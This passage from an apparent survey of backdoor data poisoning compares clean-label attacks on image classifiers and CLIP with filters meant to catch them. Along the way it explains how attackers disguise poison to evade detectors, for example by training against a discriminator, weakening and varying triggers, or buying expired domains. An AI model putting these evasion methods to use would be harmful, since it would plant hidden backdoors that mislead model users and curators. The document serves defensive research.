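
The feature collision described so far affects one chosen picture. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020) used it to plant a backdoor in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*. Their poisoned images look like ordinary members of the target class and are correctly labelled, but their features match those of pictures from another class, the source class, with a trigger pasted on. The curator never receives a picture containing the trigger, which the attacker reveals only when using the finished model.

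They tested the attack on ten pairs of ImageNet classes, adding 100 poisoned images to 800 clean ones in the target class and training a classifier to tell the two classes apart. The classifier was 98.2% accurate on clean images but only 43.7% accurate on source-class images with the trigger. Visible triggers with wrong labels, as in *BadNets*, lowered accuracy to 42.4% with the same number of poisoned images, so hiding the trigger made the attack only slightly less effective here.

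The attack was weaker on harder tasks. With 20 classes, it succeeded 69.3% of the time against a single source class and 30.7% of the time when the trigger was meant to work on every class. With 1,000 classes and 400 poisoned images, it succeeded 36% of the time.

A curator looking for a repeated patch would find nothing in such a collection. Saha and colleagues therefore tried spectral signatures, which looks for outliers along the direction in which a class's features spread the most. They told the filter which class was poisoned and had it flag 135 images. (Their text gives the size of the class as 800, but 135 is 15% of 900, the total of clean and poisoned images.)

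| Class pairs | Poisoned images | Poisoned images flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight of the ten | 100 each | 0 | 135 |
| One | 100 | 55 | 80 |
| One | 100 | 8 | 127 |

Flagging 135 images at random would catch 15 poisoned ones on average, so the filter did worse than chance for nine of the ten pairs. For eight of those pairs, all the poisoned images had lower outlier scores than the 135 flagged clean ones. Deleting the flagged images would have raised the poison rate in the class from 11.1% to 13.1%. The filter failed in the same way in the two-feature example with *d* = 6.

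This result is weaker evidence against spectral signatures than it appears. Saha and colleagues don't state which model's features they used for the filter. In their main experiments, they froze every layer of a pretrained network except the last, so the filter probably used the same features that the attacker had matched, and training on the poison could not have changed them. Tran and colleagues' method is supposed to benefit when training on the poison changes the features. The test therefore applies to a curator who reuses a frozen feature extractor, but it doesn't show what would happen if the curator trained the whole network on the suspect collection.

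Spectral signatures also examines each class separately. Saha and colleagues' poisoned images have features close to those of source-class pictures with the trigger, most of which the classifier still assigned to the source class before the attack. A filter that compares images across classes might therefore notice the poisoned images.

### Deep k-nearest neighbours

Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) built a filter on that kind of comparison in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*. A successful collision puts an image among images with a different label. The altered stop sign at (2, 8) looks fine to a reviewer, but under a suitable extractor nearly all of its neighbours are labeled "speed limit".

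1. Run every training image through a feature extractor and record the features from the layer before the output.
2. For each image, find the *k* other images with the closest features, whatever their labels.
3. Find the most common label among those *k* neighbours.
4. If the image's own label is different, remove the image.
5. Train on the images that remain.

If *k* is too small, the filter can miss poisoned images that lie close together, because it compares them mainly with each other. Suppose five altered ships, all labeled "ship", lie close together among frogs. With *k* = 3, the nearest neighbours of each altered ship are probably other altered ships, so the filter keeps all five. With *k* = 10, at most four neighbours can be altered ships and at least six are frogs, so the filter removes all five. Peri and colleagues suggest making *k* more than twice the number of poisoned images,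 and in their tests the filter started to reach its best results at about that point.

A curator doesn't know how many images are poisoned, so Peri and colleagues recommend setting *k* to between one and two times the number of images in the largest class. Much larger values remove too many clean images. For example, if each class has 50 images and *k* is 200, at most 49 neighbours can share an image's label, and a nearby class whose 50 images are all among the neighbours will outnumber them. The trained model's accuracy fell slightly once *k* exceeded twice the class size and sharply once it exceeded four times the class size.

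The filter can also fail when the target image belongs to a small class, because there may be too few clean neighbours to outvote the poison. It became less reliable when this class had less than about 70% as many images as the others. Duplicating images in the small classes until all classes were the same size brought the success rate back to nearly 100%.

Peri and colleagues tested the filter on two attacks, feature collision and convex polytope. For feature collision, they used 16 batches of 50 poisoned images. The convex polytope attack surrounds the attacked image's features with those of several poisoned images, and they tested it with 102 batches of five, each in a training set of about 500 images.

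| Filter | Collision images removed | Clean images removed | Polytope images removed | Clean images removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep k-nearest neighbours | 799 of 800 | 0.6% | 510 of 510 | 4.3% |
| Distance from the class average | 395 of 800 | 1.0% | 509 of 510 | 9.1% |
| One-class SVM (a standard outlier detector) | 168 of 800 | 1.0% | 114 of 510 | 7.1% |
| Random removal | 84 of 800 | 10.0% | 47 of 510 | 10.0% |

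None of the attacks worked after the neighbour filter had run, but the filter was less precise than its detection rates might suggest. If the collision tests used all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, it wrongly removed about 300 clean images for each batch of 50 poisoned ones, a precision of about 14%. Its precision in the polytope tests was about 19%.

The tests favoured the filter because the extractors had been trained only on clean data and because Peri and colleagues counted only batches of poison that had succeeded against an undefended model. An image that failed to reach its intended position in feature space would be harder for the filter to detect, though also less dangerous.

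### Another extractor, or training from scratch

Whether a poisoned image's features match those of the target image depends on the feature extractor. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019) reports that before 2019, researchers had demonstrated clean-label poisoning only with complete knowledge of the victim's model. Its convex polytope attack is meant to work on models the attacker can't see.

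Surrounding the attacked picture makes the attack less dependent on an exact match. Suppose the attacked picture's features *t* are a weighted average of the features *p*₁, *p*₂, … of the poisoned images, with positive weights *λ*ᵢ that add up to 1. A flat boundary puts an image in the class "ship" if *w* · *p* is greater than some number *c*. If training puts every poisoned image on that side, then

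*w* · *t* = Σ *λ*ᵢ(*w* · *p*ᵢ) > *c*,

so the attacked picture must be there too. It doesn't have to be particularly close to any of the poisoned images, as long as it lies between them. In a different extractor, the positions shift, but the attacked picture may still be inside the group.

Peri and colleagues tested their filter on eight kinds of network, including two that were not used to make the poison, and it stopped the attack on all eight. This suggests that when the poison works in a given extractor, the same extractor can usually expose it. The results don't show how often the poison carries over to another network, because the team left out the batches in which it failed.

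A curator who plans to build on a pretrained extractor should therefore screen the images with that extractor. If the filter misses a poisoned image because its features don't match another image's in that extractor, the image probably won't do much harm to a model built on it. But the image may still work against models built on other extractors, which matters if the curator publishes the collection. Running the filter with several extractors would reduce that risk but cause more false alarms.

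The choice of extractor can also weaken the attack. Peri and colleagues tried one trained so that small pixel changes moved its features less. This stopped 98.6% of the polytope attacks without any filtering, but accuracy on clean images averaged only about 85%, compared with 94% for ordinary training.

Retraining more of the network also weakens feature-collision attacks. Saha and colleagues made hidden-trigger poison that matched features in the layer just below a network's last three, then compared retraining only the last layer with retraining all three from scratch. Accuracy on images with the trigger rose from 50.4% to 64.6%. The attack still worked about a third of the time, but they had frozen the layers below the last three, so the features the attacker had matched stayed the same.

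None of this tests feature collision against a network trained from scratch. Even when Shafahi and colleagues retrained every layer, they started from pretrained weights. *MetaPoison* (2020) described feature collision as the dominant approach to clean-label poisoning at the time and claimed the first success against deep networks trained from random starting weights. Its method estimates how training on the poisoned images will change the model, then alters them to make the trained model misclassify the target image. These poisoned images do not need to match another image's features, so comparing their labels with those of their neighbours in feature space may not reveal them.

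Training from scratch also causes a problem for the neighbour filter. If the curator trains a network on the suspect collection and uses its features, a poisoned image may already have moved back among images with its own label, as it did in Shafahi and colleagues' experiment with a single poisoned image. Its neighbours would then share its label, and the filter would keep it. Filters that look for outliers within a class usually work better with a model that has trained on the poison, but the neighbour filter is probably safer with one that has not. Peri and colleagues acknowledge that their method may be less effective when the features don't cluster as they expect.

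### Sunglasses and tennis balls as triggers

An attacker who uses a physical object as the trigger needs no digital access to the images the trained model receives. *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (Dao, Le and colleagues, 2024) combines this idea with hidden triggers. In its main scenario, when a particular employee puts on sunglasses, a face-recognition system identifies him as the chief executive. The poisoned training images are faintly altered, correctly labeled photographs of the executive and contain no sunglasses.

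For the face tests, the researchers took 21,238 pictures of ten volunteers with seven accessories. They also photographed cats with a tennis ball, a phone and a book, and combined these photos with an existing collection of mammal pictures. They then fine-tuned pretrained networks on poisoned versions of the data.

They compared feature matching, which works like Saha and colleagues' attack, with gradient matching. A gradient is the direction in which training pushes the network's weights. In gradient matching, the attacker alters the images so that training on them pushes the weights in the same direction as training on the mislabelled sunglasses pictures would.

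| Pair of people | Feature matching | Gradient matching | Gradient matching with half the pixel change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 7 | 86.9% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| 2 and 0 | 0.0% | 99.4% | 0.0% |
| 4 and 3 | 12.8% | 98.6% | 48.9% |
| 6 and 8 | 22.9% | 98.3% | 21.8% |
| 9 and 5 | 30.4% | 97.8% | 51.4% |

The table gives attack success rates with 10% of the target person's images poisoned. Feature matching was weak for four of the five pairs. Gradient matching was highly effective, but much less so for the same four pairs when Dao and colleagues halved the permitted pixel change. Making the poison harder to see therefore weakened the attack here, unlike in the dog and fish experiment, where a frozen extractor made the attack much easier.

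With a tennis ball as the trigger, feature matching succeeded at most 1% of the time on the animal pictures, and gradient matching at most 36%. Dao and colleagues suggest that sunglasses work better because they cover the eyes and nose, which a face-recognition system relies on, while a tennis ball leaves the cat in plain view.

In the exceptional case of people 1 and 7, the network misidentified person 1 as person 7 in 26% of the sunglasses pictures even with no poisoned images. Dao and colleagues think person 7's ordinary glasses resembled the sunglasses. Removing training images that looked too much like the trigger greatly reduced the attack's success. Curators can look for such resemblances in advance, for example by checking whether only one person in a face collection wears dark frames.

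Dao and colleagues conclude that common defences don't easily stop these attacks, because the attacks break the assumptions those defences rely on. But people can sometimes notice an attack once the system is in use, because other objects or other people sometimes trigger the backdoor by accident. If the system identifies several employees with unrelated accessories as the same executive, someone may become suspicious.

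### UltraClean: smoothing the image and checking the answer

*UltraClean* (Zhao and Lao, 2023; revised December 2025) proposes a filter aimed especially at clean-label poison. The filter compares each image with smoothed copies of itself rather than with other images, on the theory that smoothing removes the attacker's faint alterations but leaves the ordinary content.

The curator trains a model on the suspect collection and makes two smoothed copies of every image. One copy replaces each pixel with the median of the pixels around it. The other replaces it with a weighted average of pixels whose surroundings look similar. The outlier score is

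*s* = ‖*v* − *v*₁‖₁ + ‖*v* − *v*₂‖₁,

where *v*, *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the model's class probabilities for the original and the two copies, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences. Suppose a model with two classes gives the original probabilities of 90% and 10%, and gives the copies 20% and 80%, and 30% and 70%. The score is 1.4 + 1.2 = 2.6. If the copies had received 88% and 12%, and 85% and 15%, the score would have been only 0.14. The curator removes a chosen share of the images, starting with the highest scores, and trains a new model on the rest.

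When Zhao and Lao specified which class was poisoned, the filter caught between 72% and 100% of the hidden-trigger poisoned images in ten tests, and the attack then succeeded less than 5% of the time in nine of them. They compared these results with figures for spectral signatures, but they copied those figures from Saha and colleagues' paper, so the comparison doesn't independently confirm Saha and colleagues' results.

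They also tried it on all of ImageNet, which has more than a million training images, with 400 poisoned images in one class. This is closer to a curator's situation, because the filter had no information about which class was poisoned. The next table includes two other clean-label attacks on smaller datasets. One is the type Turner and colleagues designed, and the other, SIG, adds a faint wave pattern across the whole image.

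| Attack and dataset | Share of all images removed | Poisoned images caught | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden trigger, ImageNet | 1% | 57.3% | 48.0% | 9.2% |
| Hidden trigger, ImageNet | 4% | 83.5% | 48.0% | 0.0% |
| Turner and colleagues' type, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 88.8% | 99.98% | 75.0% |
| Turner and colleagues' type, CIFAR-10 | 30% | 97.4% | 99.98% | 1.6% |
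| SIG, traffic signs | 10% | 9.5% | 51.5% | 40.1% |
| SIG, traffic signs | 30% | 39.9% | 51.5% | 1.9% |

Removing 1% of ImageNet caught 57.3% of the poisoned images, 57 times as many as removing images at random would. However, more than 10,000 images were removed to catch 229, so only about 2% of the flagged images were poisoned. That rate is too low to identify who supplied the poison, but losing the clean images hardly affected the model's accuracy.

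On SIG, removing 10% of the images removed 9.5% of the poisoned ones, which is no better than picking images at random. This is probably because a broad wave survives smoothing, while fine noise doesn't. Removing 30% stopped the attack, even though about 89 of the 148 poisoned images remained, but it also cut accuracy on clean images from 95.5% to 88.5%.

Zhao and Lao suggest that removing 30% would be good enough in practice, and they found almost no loss of accuracy when they did this to a clean version of CIFAR-10. But that means deleting 15,000 good images, and, as with spectral signatures, a curator can't use the filter to find out whether a collection is poisoned.

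Zhao and Lao also tested whether an attacker could get past the filter by making the alterations fainter. Against weaker versions of Turner and colleagues' type of attack, the filter caught 71% to 89% of the poison, and the attacks still succeeded 22% to 48% of the time after retraining. These results are clearly worse than their best on the same kind of attack, where the remaining success rate was about 1%, though Zhao and Lao present them as consistently strong.

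Some recent clean-label backdoors don't use feature matching. *Checkerboard* (2026) presents a trigger computed from a formula that needs neither a substitute model nor the data, and reports that it consistently outperforms earlier clean-label attacks with similarly limited pixel changes. There is no particular reason to expect the neighbour filter to catch these images, since nothing pushes their features towards another class before training. But the trigger alternates regularly from pixel to pixel, which makes it a high-frequency pattern, so checking image frequencies or comparing the images with smoothed copies would be a sensible first test.

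## Poisoned images designed to blend into their class after training

Feature collision gives a poisoned image features unlike those of other images with its label. Other attackers try to make the trained model give poisoned images nearly the same features as clean images of the target class, so that a filter can't separate them. How closely they can match those features depends on who trains the model.

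### Attackers who also train the model

Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, studied an attacker who controls the training. This attacker can make similar features part of the training objective. A second network, the discriminator, receives an image's features and guesses whether the image contains the trigger. The attacker trains the classifier to minimise

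*L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) − *λL*ᴅ(*D*(*h*(*x*)), *b*(*x*)).

The first term is the ordinary classification loss for an image *x* with label *y*. In the second, *h*(*x*) stands for the image's features, *D* is the discriminator, *b*(*x*) is 1 if the image contains the trigger and 0 if not, *L*ᴅ is the discriminator's error, and *λ* is a weight. Because of the minus sign, the total loss falls as the discriminator's error rises. The two networks train against each other until, ideally, the features no longer reveal whether an image contains the trigger.

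On CIFAR-10, spectral signatures cut the success rate of an ordinary backdoor to 1.5%, but the disguised backdoor still worked 97.3% of the time. With activation clustering, the figures were 1.9% and 96.2%. A third defence removes the neurons that respond most to the trigger. It eliminated the ordinary backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy, but eliminating the disguised one cut the model's accuracy to about 20%, compared with 10% for random guessing.

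These results depend on features from the attacker's own model. The poisoned images had only a white square in one corner and a wrong label. If a curator trained a new network on them, the attacker would not have shaped its features, and the filters would probably work, judging by the 1.5% and 1.9% results. The attack threatens a customer who pays someone else to train a model and then screens the data with that model's features.

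Qi and colleagues list five other attacks that require the attacker to control training, including one by Doan, Lao and Li (2021) that tries to hide changes in both the image and its features. They say that such attacks have made poisoned and clean images completely indistinguishable in feature space. Someone who only supplies images can't add a term to the curator's training objective, so they have to influence the features through the data.

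### Weakening latent separation through the data alone

Qi and colleagues suggest that latent separation occurs both because the trigger dominates the rest of the picture and because the network learns a separate shortcut for poisoned images that uses only the trigger. Recognising a deer and recognising a yellow square are unrelated tasks, and ordinary training doesn't push a network to represent them in the same way.

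Their attacks weaken both causes by adding images that contain the trigger but keep their correct labels. If the trigger appears with the label "deer" in some images and with the true label in others, the network can't classify them all by the trigger alone. It has to combine the trigger with the ordinary content of each image.

In a made-up example, a network adds up points for "deer" and "truck", and a typical truck picture gives "truck" 10 points. If every truck with a trigger has the label "deer", training can make the trigger worth 20 points for "deer", and the network matches all the labels. The poisoned images then differ from clean deer by 20 points on the trigger's feature. If some trucks with a trigger keep the label "truck", the network misclassifies them when the trigger is worth 20 points. A value nearer 10 fits the labels better because small details of each picture can then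 tip the decision either way, and it also brings the poisoned images closer to the clean ones.

A trigger worth only 10 points is also unreliable for the attacker. Qi and colleagues compensate by making the triggers in the training images weaker than the one the attacker uses later. Chen and colleagues had used the same method to keep human inspectors from noticing faint glasses. Qi and colleagues also vary the trigger from image to image, so that the poisoned images scatter in feature space instead of forming a compact group.

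### What the four feature filters caught

Qi and colleagues built one such attack from a blended overlay and another from patches. They tested both on CIFAR-10 with 150 mislabelled images, as in their tests of the six standard attacks.

| Filter | Overlay images detected | Overlay attack success after cleaning | Patch images detected | Patch attack success after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.5% | – | 97.5% |
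| Spectral signatures | 13.3% | 62.0% | 10.0% | 93.1% |
| Activation clustering | 0.0% | 76.0% | 0.0% | 97.5% |
| SCAn | 0.0% | 78.2% | 0.0% | 97.5% |
| SPECTRE | 6.9% | 69.0% | 0.0% | 94.8% |

SPECTRE, the best filter against the six standard attacks, caught almost none of these images. The spectral signatures filter did best, catching about 20 of the 150 overlay images. It also deleted about 4.5% of the clean images, so it caught only about three times as many poisoned images as deleting the same number of images at random would have.

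The tests are good evidence that the disguise caused the failure. SPECTRE caught 96.4% of the poisoned images in the ordinary overlay attack, which uses the same overlay picture. The patches differed from the one in *BadNets*, so Qi and colleagues also ran a control attack with the new patches but without the correctly labelled images. In that control, SPECTRE caught 94.7% of the poisoned images and SCAn caught 92.0%.

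The detection rates leave out correctly labelled images with triggers. Qi and colleagues do not count these as malicious, because such images can't plant a backdoor by themselves. A curator might still want to know about them, since they come from the same attacker.

### What the disguise costs the attacker

Before any filtering, the disguised overlay attack succeeded 76.5% of the time, compared with 89.0% for the ordinary version. Using more correctly labelled images made the poison harder to detect but weakened the attack. At the largest number tested, SPECTRE caught none of the poison, but the attack succeeded only 56.5% of the time. The patch attack's success rate dropped much less, to 98.8%, compared with 100% for the control attack.

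The overlay attack also needs both parts of the disguise. When the attack left out the correctly labelled images, SPECTRE caught 67.3% of the poison, and the attack succeeded only 9.1% of the time after retraining. When it left out the weaker, varied triggers, it succeeded 52.1% of the time before filtering and 32.5% after.

The attacker also has to keep the number of poisoned images low. When Qi and colleagues raised it to about 1,000, both attacks became much easier to detect because the network learned a strong signal for the trigger despite the disguise. But using few images is not enough without the disguise, since SPECTRE still caught 84.0% of the poisoned images when the ordinary overlay attack used only 50.

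Even when the filters failed, poisoned and clean images still differed in feature space, though much less than in ordinary attacks. Qi and colleagues measured this by using their knowledge of which images were poisoned to find the flat boundary that best divided the two groups. A curator lacks that knowledge and can't draw the same boundary, but the remaining difference means a better filter may be possible. They leave open whether an attacker who only supplies images could remove the difference entirely.

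Detection also depends on the type of network. When Qi and colleagues switched to VGG-16, spectral signatures caught 59.3% of the overlay images and 53.3% of the patched ones. On MobileNet-V2, that filter caught about 3% of each. The other three filters caught nothing on either network. A curator might therefore find some of the poison by trying several networks, but could not rely on this.

Results on other datasets are mixed. On the larger photographs of Imagenette, SPECTRE caught every poisoned image in the ordinary attacks and none in the disguised ones. On German traffic signs, it also caught none of the disguised images, but it had missed the ordinary overlay attack too, so this is little evidence that the disguise helped. Spectral signatures caught 43.0% of the disguised overlays and 74.4% of the disguised patches on the traffic signs, but deleted roughly a fifth to a quarter of the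 clean data.

Most of the mislabelled images in these attacks come from other classes, so a reviewer could still see a truck labelled "deer". Qi and colleagues did not test human inspection, but Zeng and colleagues' inspectors caught about 89% of images in which both the label and the pixels had changed. On Imagenette, Qi and colleagues needed more visible triggers for the attacks to work. The correctly labelled images give reviewers another clue, because the same pattern appears under several labels.

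### Confusion Training

The four feature filters train a model in the usual way and rely on the poisoned images standing out. In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), largely the same team, argue that this wastes the curator's main advantage. Once the images are in the collection, the curator can change the training to make the poison stand out, and the attacker has no further influence.

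Their method, Confusion Training, does this with a small set of trusted images.

1. Give the trusted images random labels.
2. Train a model on these and on the suspect collection together, with much more weight on the randomly labelled images.
3. Check which images in the suspect collection the model still assigns to their given labels, and treat those as suspects.

The random labels prevent the model from learning how an image's content relates to its label. A frog, for example, is labeled "ship" in one picture and "cat" in another. But none of the trusted images contains the trigger, so nothing contradicts the rule that a trigger means "deer". The model's predictions therefore match the labels of most poisoned images but not those of most clean ones. With ten classes, even a model guessing at random would match about a tenth of the clean labels, so a match makes an image suspicious but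 doesn't prove that it is poisoned.

Qi and colleagues give a range of 250 to 2,000 trusted images for CIFAR-10. They suggest that a curator could take the photographs or use Zeng and colleagues' method to select clean images from a poisoned collection. A poisoned image in the trusted set would be harmful because its random label would contradict the rule the method tries to preserve.

In the reported tests, Confusion Training did better than 14 other defences against 14 kinds of attack, including some that suppress latent separation. The tests used four datasets, three of images and one of malware. The threat model allows the attacker to know which defences the curator might use, but an attacker who tries to evade feature filters may not have prepared for Confusion Training.

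*ASSET* (Pan, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) points out that the method assumes the model can still learn the trigger after losing the connection between content and labels. This is reasonable for a yellow square, which has nothing to do with deer. But some clean-label attacks use a trigger closely tied to the ordinary features of the target class. If the random labels stop the model from learning those features, it may not learn the trigger either.

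### ASSET

Pan and colleagues' own method, ASSET, also changes the training, but with two opposing goals. It adjusts a model to make a chosen loss small on a trusted set while making it large on the whole suspect collection.

Clean images in the collection resemble the trusted ones, so the two adjustments largely cancel out for them. Poisoned images have no counterpart in the trusted set, so only the second adjustment affects their distinctive features. This leaves them with a high loss, and the curator flags any image whose loss exceeds a threshold.

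This simple version fails when there is little poison or when the model learns the poison no faster than the clean images. Raising the loss then outweighs lowering it, and clean and poisoned images both end up with a high loss. ASSET therefore first uses a similar procedure to pick out the images most likely to be poisoned, and raises the loss only on those. Because clean images make up a much smaller share of this group, the loss on clean images overall stays low.

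Spectral signatures and SPECTRE require the curator to guess the poison rate, but ASSET sets its threshold from the data. Its trusted images also don't need labels. Pan and colleagues present this as an advantage over Confusion Training, which they say needs at least 2,000 labelled images, though Qi and colleagues put the minimum at 250.

ASSET can work without labels, so it also suits self-supervised learning, in which a network first learns features from unlabelled images. Pan and colleagues adapted older filters to this setting, and each had an average detection rate below 26%. They report that ASSET's average was 69.3% higher than the best of these, and 33.2% higher than the best existing method when a curator fine-tunes a pretrained model. Filters based on features are much less effective with fine-tuning, because poisoned images stand out less in a fine-tuned feature space than in one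 trained from scratch.

Pan and colleagues say that ASSET was the only detection method that was consistently reliable across 56 combinations of attack and training method, and that every other detection method failed on Narcissus, the leading clean-label attack. Four of ASSET's five authors had helped design Narcissus, so an independent check is more informative.

### Telltale: following each image through training

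Gao, Peng and colleagues ran such a check in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, a paper at the 2025 NDSS security conference that presents a rival method, Telltale. Telltale needs no trusted set and trains the model normally. It tracks how each image's loss changes during training, whereas the feature filters use only the finished model.

1. Train a classifier on the suspect collection and record every image's loss after each pass through the data.
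2. Discard the part of the record from before the model's performance levels off.
3. Use a small network to compress the rest of each record, which removes noise.
4. Apply a Fourier transform, which describes the compressed record as a sum of slow and fast waves, much as the frequency detector describes the pixels of an image.
5. Group the images by these waves and flag the ones that do not belong to the main group.

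The waves are useful because no simple rule about the size of the loss works for every attack. With an ordinary patch trigger, poisoned images had a lower loss than clean ones throughout training. With Narcissus they had a higher loss, and with a trigger that works on only one class, the losses of poisoned and clean images overlapped.

Telltale's last step uses DBSCAN, a clustering method that does not have to split the data into two groups. When Gao and colleagues replaced it with *k*-means, which activation clustering uses, Telltale flagged about half of a clean dataset. Removing the wave transform also made Telltale less accurate, with a detection rate of 83.30% and a false-alarm rate of 40.10% in one test. The full method detected 99.90% of *BadNets* images, with a false-alarm rate of 0.17%.

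Telltale detected about 97% of images with either of two less visible triggers, a warp and one that varies with the image. Gao and colleagues suggest that the missed images had no backdoor effect, but their count only partly supports this, because the model put 27 of the 67 missed warped images in the target class.

### The three methods on the same attacks

Gao and colleagues ran all three methods on CIFAR-10. Each cell shows the detection rate followed by the false-alarm rate.

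| Test | Confusion Training | ASSET | Telltale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 12.00% / 8.31% | 90.72% / 1.46% | 95.52% / 0.61% |
| Trigger that works on one class only | 96.80% / 2.35% | 73.38% / 37.52% | 97.55% / 0.45% |
| Qi and colleagues' disguised overlay | 93.45% / 4.90% | 65.34% / 24.61% | 95.33% / 1.97% |
| Clean dataset | – / 6.59% | – / 37.02% | – / 1.24% |

The overlay result is the most relevant to attacks on latent separation. SPECTRE caught 6.9% of these images, while Confusion Training and Telltale caught well over 90%. The attack that evades the feature filters can therefore still be caught by some other filters that use a trained model.

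The flags are much less precise than the detection rates suggest. With 150 poisoned images among 50,000, Telltale would correctly flag 143 and wrongly flag about 980, a precision of 13%. By the same calculation, precision is about 5% for Confusion Training and under 1% for ASSET. Gao and colleagues state in their abstract that Telltale's false-alarm rate never exceeded 0.61%, but they report higher rates for the overlay attack and the clean dataset.

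ASSET has a serious drawback: on the clean dataset, it would delete about 18,500 good images, compared with 3,300 for Confusion Training and 620 for Telltale. Gao and colleagues explain that ASSET assumes the data is poisoned, so a curator with no reason to suspect poisoning should be wary of using it. But the comparison also confirms that ASSET detects Narcissus well, which supports Pan and colleagues' claim. As they had predicted, Confusion Training did barely better than random flagging on that attack.

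All of these figures come from the team that designed Telltale, who had an interest in the other two methods doing worse. The table also doesn't show how well any of the methods would work against poison designed to evade it. The disguised overlay targets latent separation, which none of the three relies on directly. Gao and colleagues report no test in which the attacker knew about Telltale.

An attacker who knew that a curator relied on Confusion Training or ASSET might not need to design a new attack. Narcissus could evade Confusion Training, and a trigger that works on only one class could evade ASSET. Running both methods would cover both cases, because each did well where the other did badly, but a curator who deleted every image that either one flagged could lose more than a third of a clean collection. Telltale has no such gap in this table, though the table covers few attacks and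 none were designed to evade Telltale.

### Lilith: triggers that are absent from the training images

The attack in *Lilith* (Feng, Su and colleagues, 2026) instead aims for a backdoor that responds both to the one trigger in all the poisoned images and to other patterns that never appeared in training. The attacker only supplies images and does not know the curator's network, so they use a substitute model to look for patterns that produce features similar to the original trigger's.

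With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the trigger from the training images worked 99.5% of the time, and the unseen patterns worked 97.1% of the time on average. With 0.5% poisoned, the unseen patterns worked at least 90% of the time on every combination of five datasets and five networks. A user who blocks incoming images containing the training trigger would therefore still be exposed to the unseen patterns. Finding the poisoned images and retraining without them is a better defense, because the unseen patterns depend on the same backdoor.

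It is unclear how easily a curator could find these poisoned images. Feng and colleagues ran all the detection tests themselves. Three detectors had accuracy near chance and missed most of the poisoned examples, and a fourth gave similar scores to clean and triggered images. Several of these detectors check images sent to a finished model rather than screen a training set. For spectral signatures, they give no detection rate, only a plot in which clean and poisoned images overlap. They did not test SPECTRE, Confusion Training, ASSET or Telltale.

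Filters might do better than this suggests. Lilith is designed to gather triggered images into a compact region of feature space on the target class's side of the boundary, whereas Qi and colleagues' attacks scatter the poisoned images. Clustering filters look for compact groups, but they would find this one only if it lay far enough from the clean images. Feng and colleagues also found that defences that reshape a model's features generally weakened the backdoor more than those that clean up incoming images, but often reduced accuracy more too.

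People can probably see Lilith's changes too. Feng and colleagues call the changes subtle but did not test whether human inspectors notice them. Their example triggers have an average peak signal-to-noise ratio of 24.76, close to the highest score among the visible-trigger attacks in Gong and colleagues' comparison. Lilith's poisoned images also have wrong labels by default, which gives a reviewer a second clue.

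## Screening captioned images and the training data of image generators

Most of the filters described so far compare an image with others that have the same label. Images collected from the web usually have captions instead. One picture of a dog might have the caption "our new puppy" and another "Sunday on the beach", so there is no fixed class in which to look for outliers. To run spectral signatures, for example, a curator would first have to decide which images belong together.

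The collections are also too large for anyone to view. LAION-Aesthetic, which many developers use to train image generators, contains 600 million captioned images. One person spending three seconds on each would need 57 years without a break. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) reports that collectors typically do little more than run an automated filter that discards images that don't match their captions. Like label checking, this filter can miss altered images whose captions are accurate.

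Many web datasets store links instead of images, so anyone who gains control of a linked address can change what the curator downloads. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could poison 0.01% of such a dataset for $10 by buying expired web domains. Poisoning 0.1% would cost about $10,000.

### Poisoning CLIP with a few hundred images

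Contrastive language-image pretraining (CLIP) trains two networks together. One turns an image into features, and the other turns a caption into features in the same space. Training pulls each image towards its own caption and pushes it away from the other captions in the same batch. For image *j*, the loss is

−log( exp(*s*ⱼⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*s*ⱼₖ) ),

where *s*ⱼₖ is the scaled similarity between image *j* and caption *k*. In a batch of two, an image that scores 3 with its own caption and 1 with the other has a loss of about 0.13. If the scores were the other way round, the loss would be about 2.13. A second term does the same for each caption, comparing it with all the images.

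The trained model can classify pictures without a fixed list of classes. The user writes captions such as "a photo of a banana" and "a photo of a truck", and the model picks the caption whose features are closest to the picture's.

Huang and colleagues trained CLIP models on the 2.3 million images still available from Conceptual Captions, a dataset of about 3.3 million captioned web images. In their main attack, the poisoned images had a small patch and a caption about bananas. Poisoning 0.01% of the data, or about 230 images, gave an attack success rate of 100%. They contrast this poisoning rate with the 1% to 10% that attacks on ordinary classifiers generally need, though Chen and colleagues' attack on face recognition worked with about 0.008%.

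### The density-ratio score

Poisoned images with the same trigger and similar captions end up close together in feature space and far from everything else. In the full collection, a poisoned image would therefore have many near neighbours, all of them poisoned. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring each image within a random batch of 2,048. At a poison rate of 0.01%, a poisoned image is the only poisoned one in its batch about 81% of the time. Its nearest neighbours are then distant clean images, so its neighbourhood is unusually sparse.

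To measure sparseness, let *d*(*q*) be the distance from an image *q* to its *k*th nearest neighbour. The density-ratio score, which Huang and colleagues call the simplified local outlier factor, is

score(*q*) = (1/*k*) Σ *d*(*q*)/*d*(*o*),

where the sum runs over the *k* nearest neighbours *o*. A score near 1 means that the image's surroundings are about as crowded as those of its neighbours. A high score means that they are much emptier.

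Suppose there is only one feature, *k* is 2, and five clean images have the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The image at 2 is 1 away from its second-nearest neighbour. The same is true of its neighbours at 1 and 3, so its score is 1. A poisoned image at 10 has its nearest neighbours at 4 and 3, so it is 7 away from its second-nearest neighbour. Those two neighbours are 2 and 1 away from their own second-nearest neighbours, so the poisoned image's score is (7/2 + 7/1)/2 = 5.25.

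The ratio matters when some kinds of image are naturally more varied than others. If five clean images of an unusual subject have the values 100, 107, 114, 121 and 128, the middle one is also 7 away from its second-nearest neighbour. By distance alone, it would look as suspicious as the poisoned image, but its density-ratio score is 1 because its neighbours are equally spread out.

### Detection on two types of network

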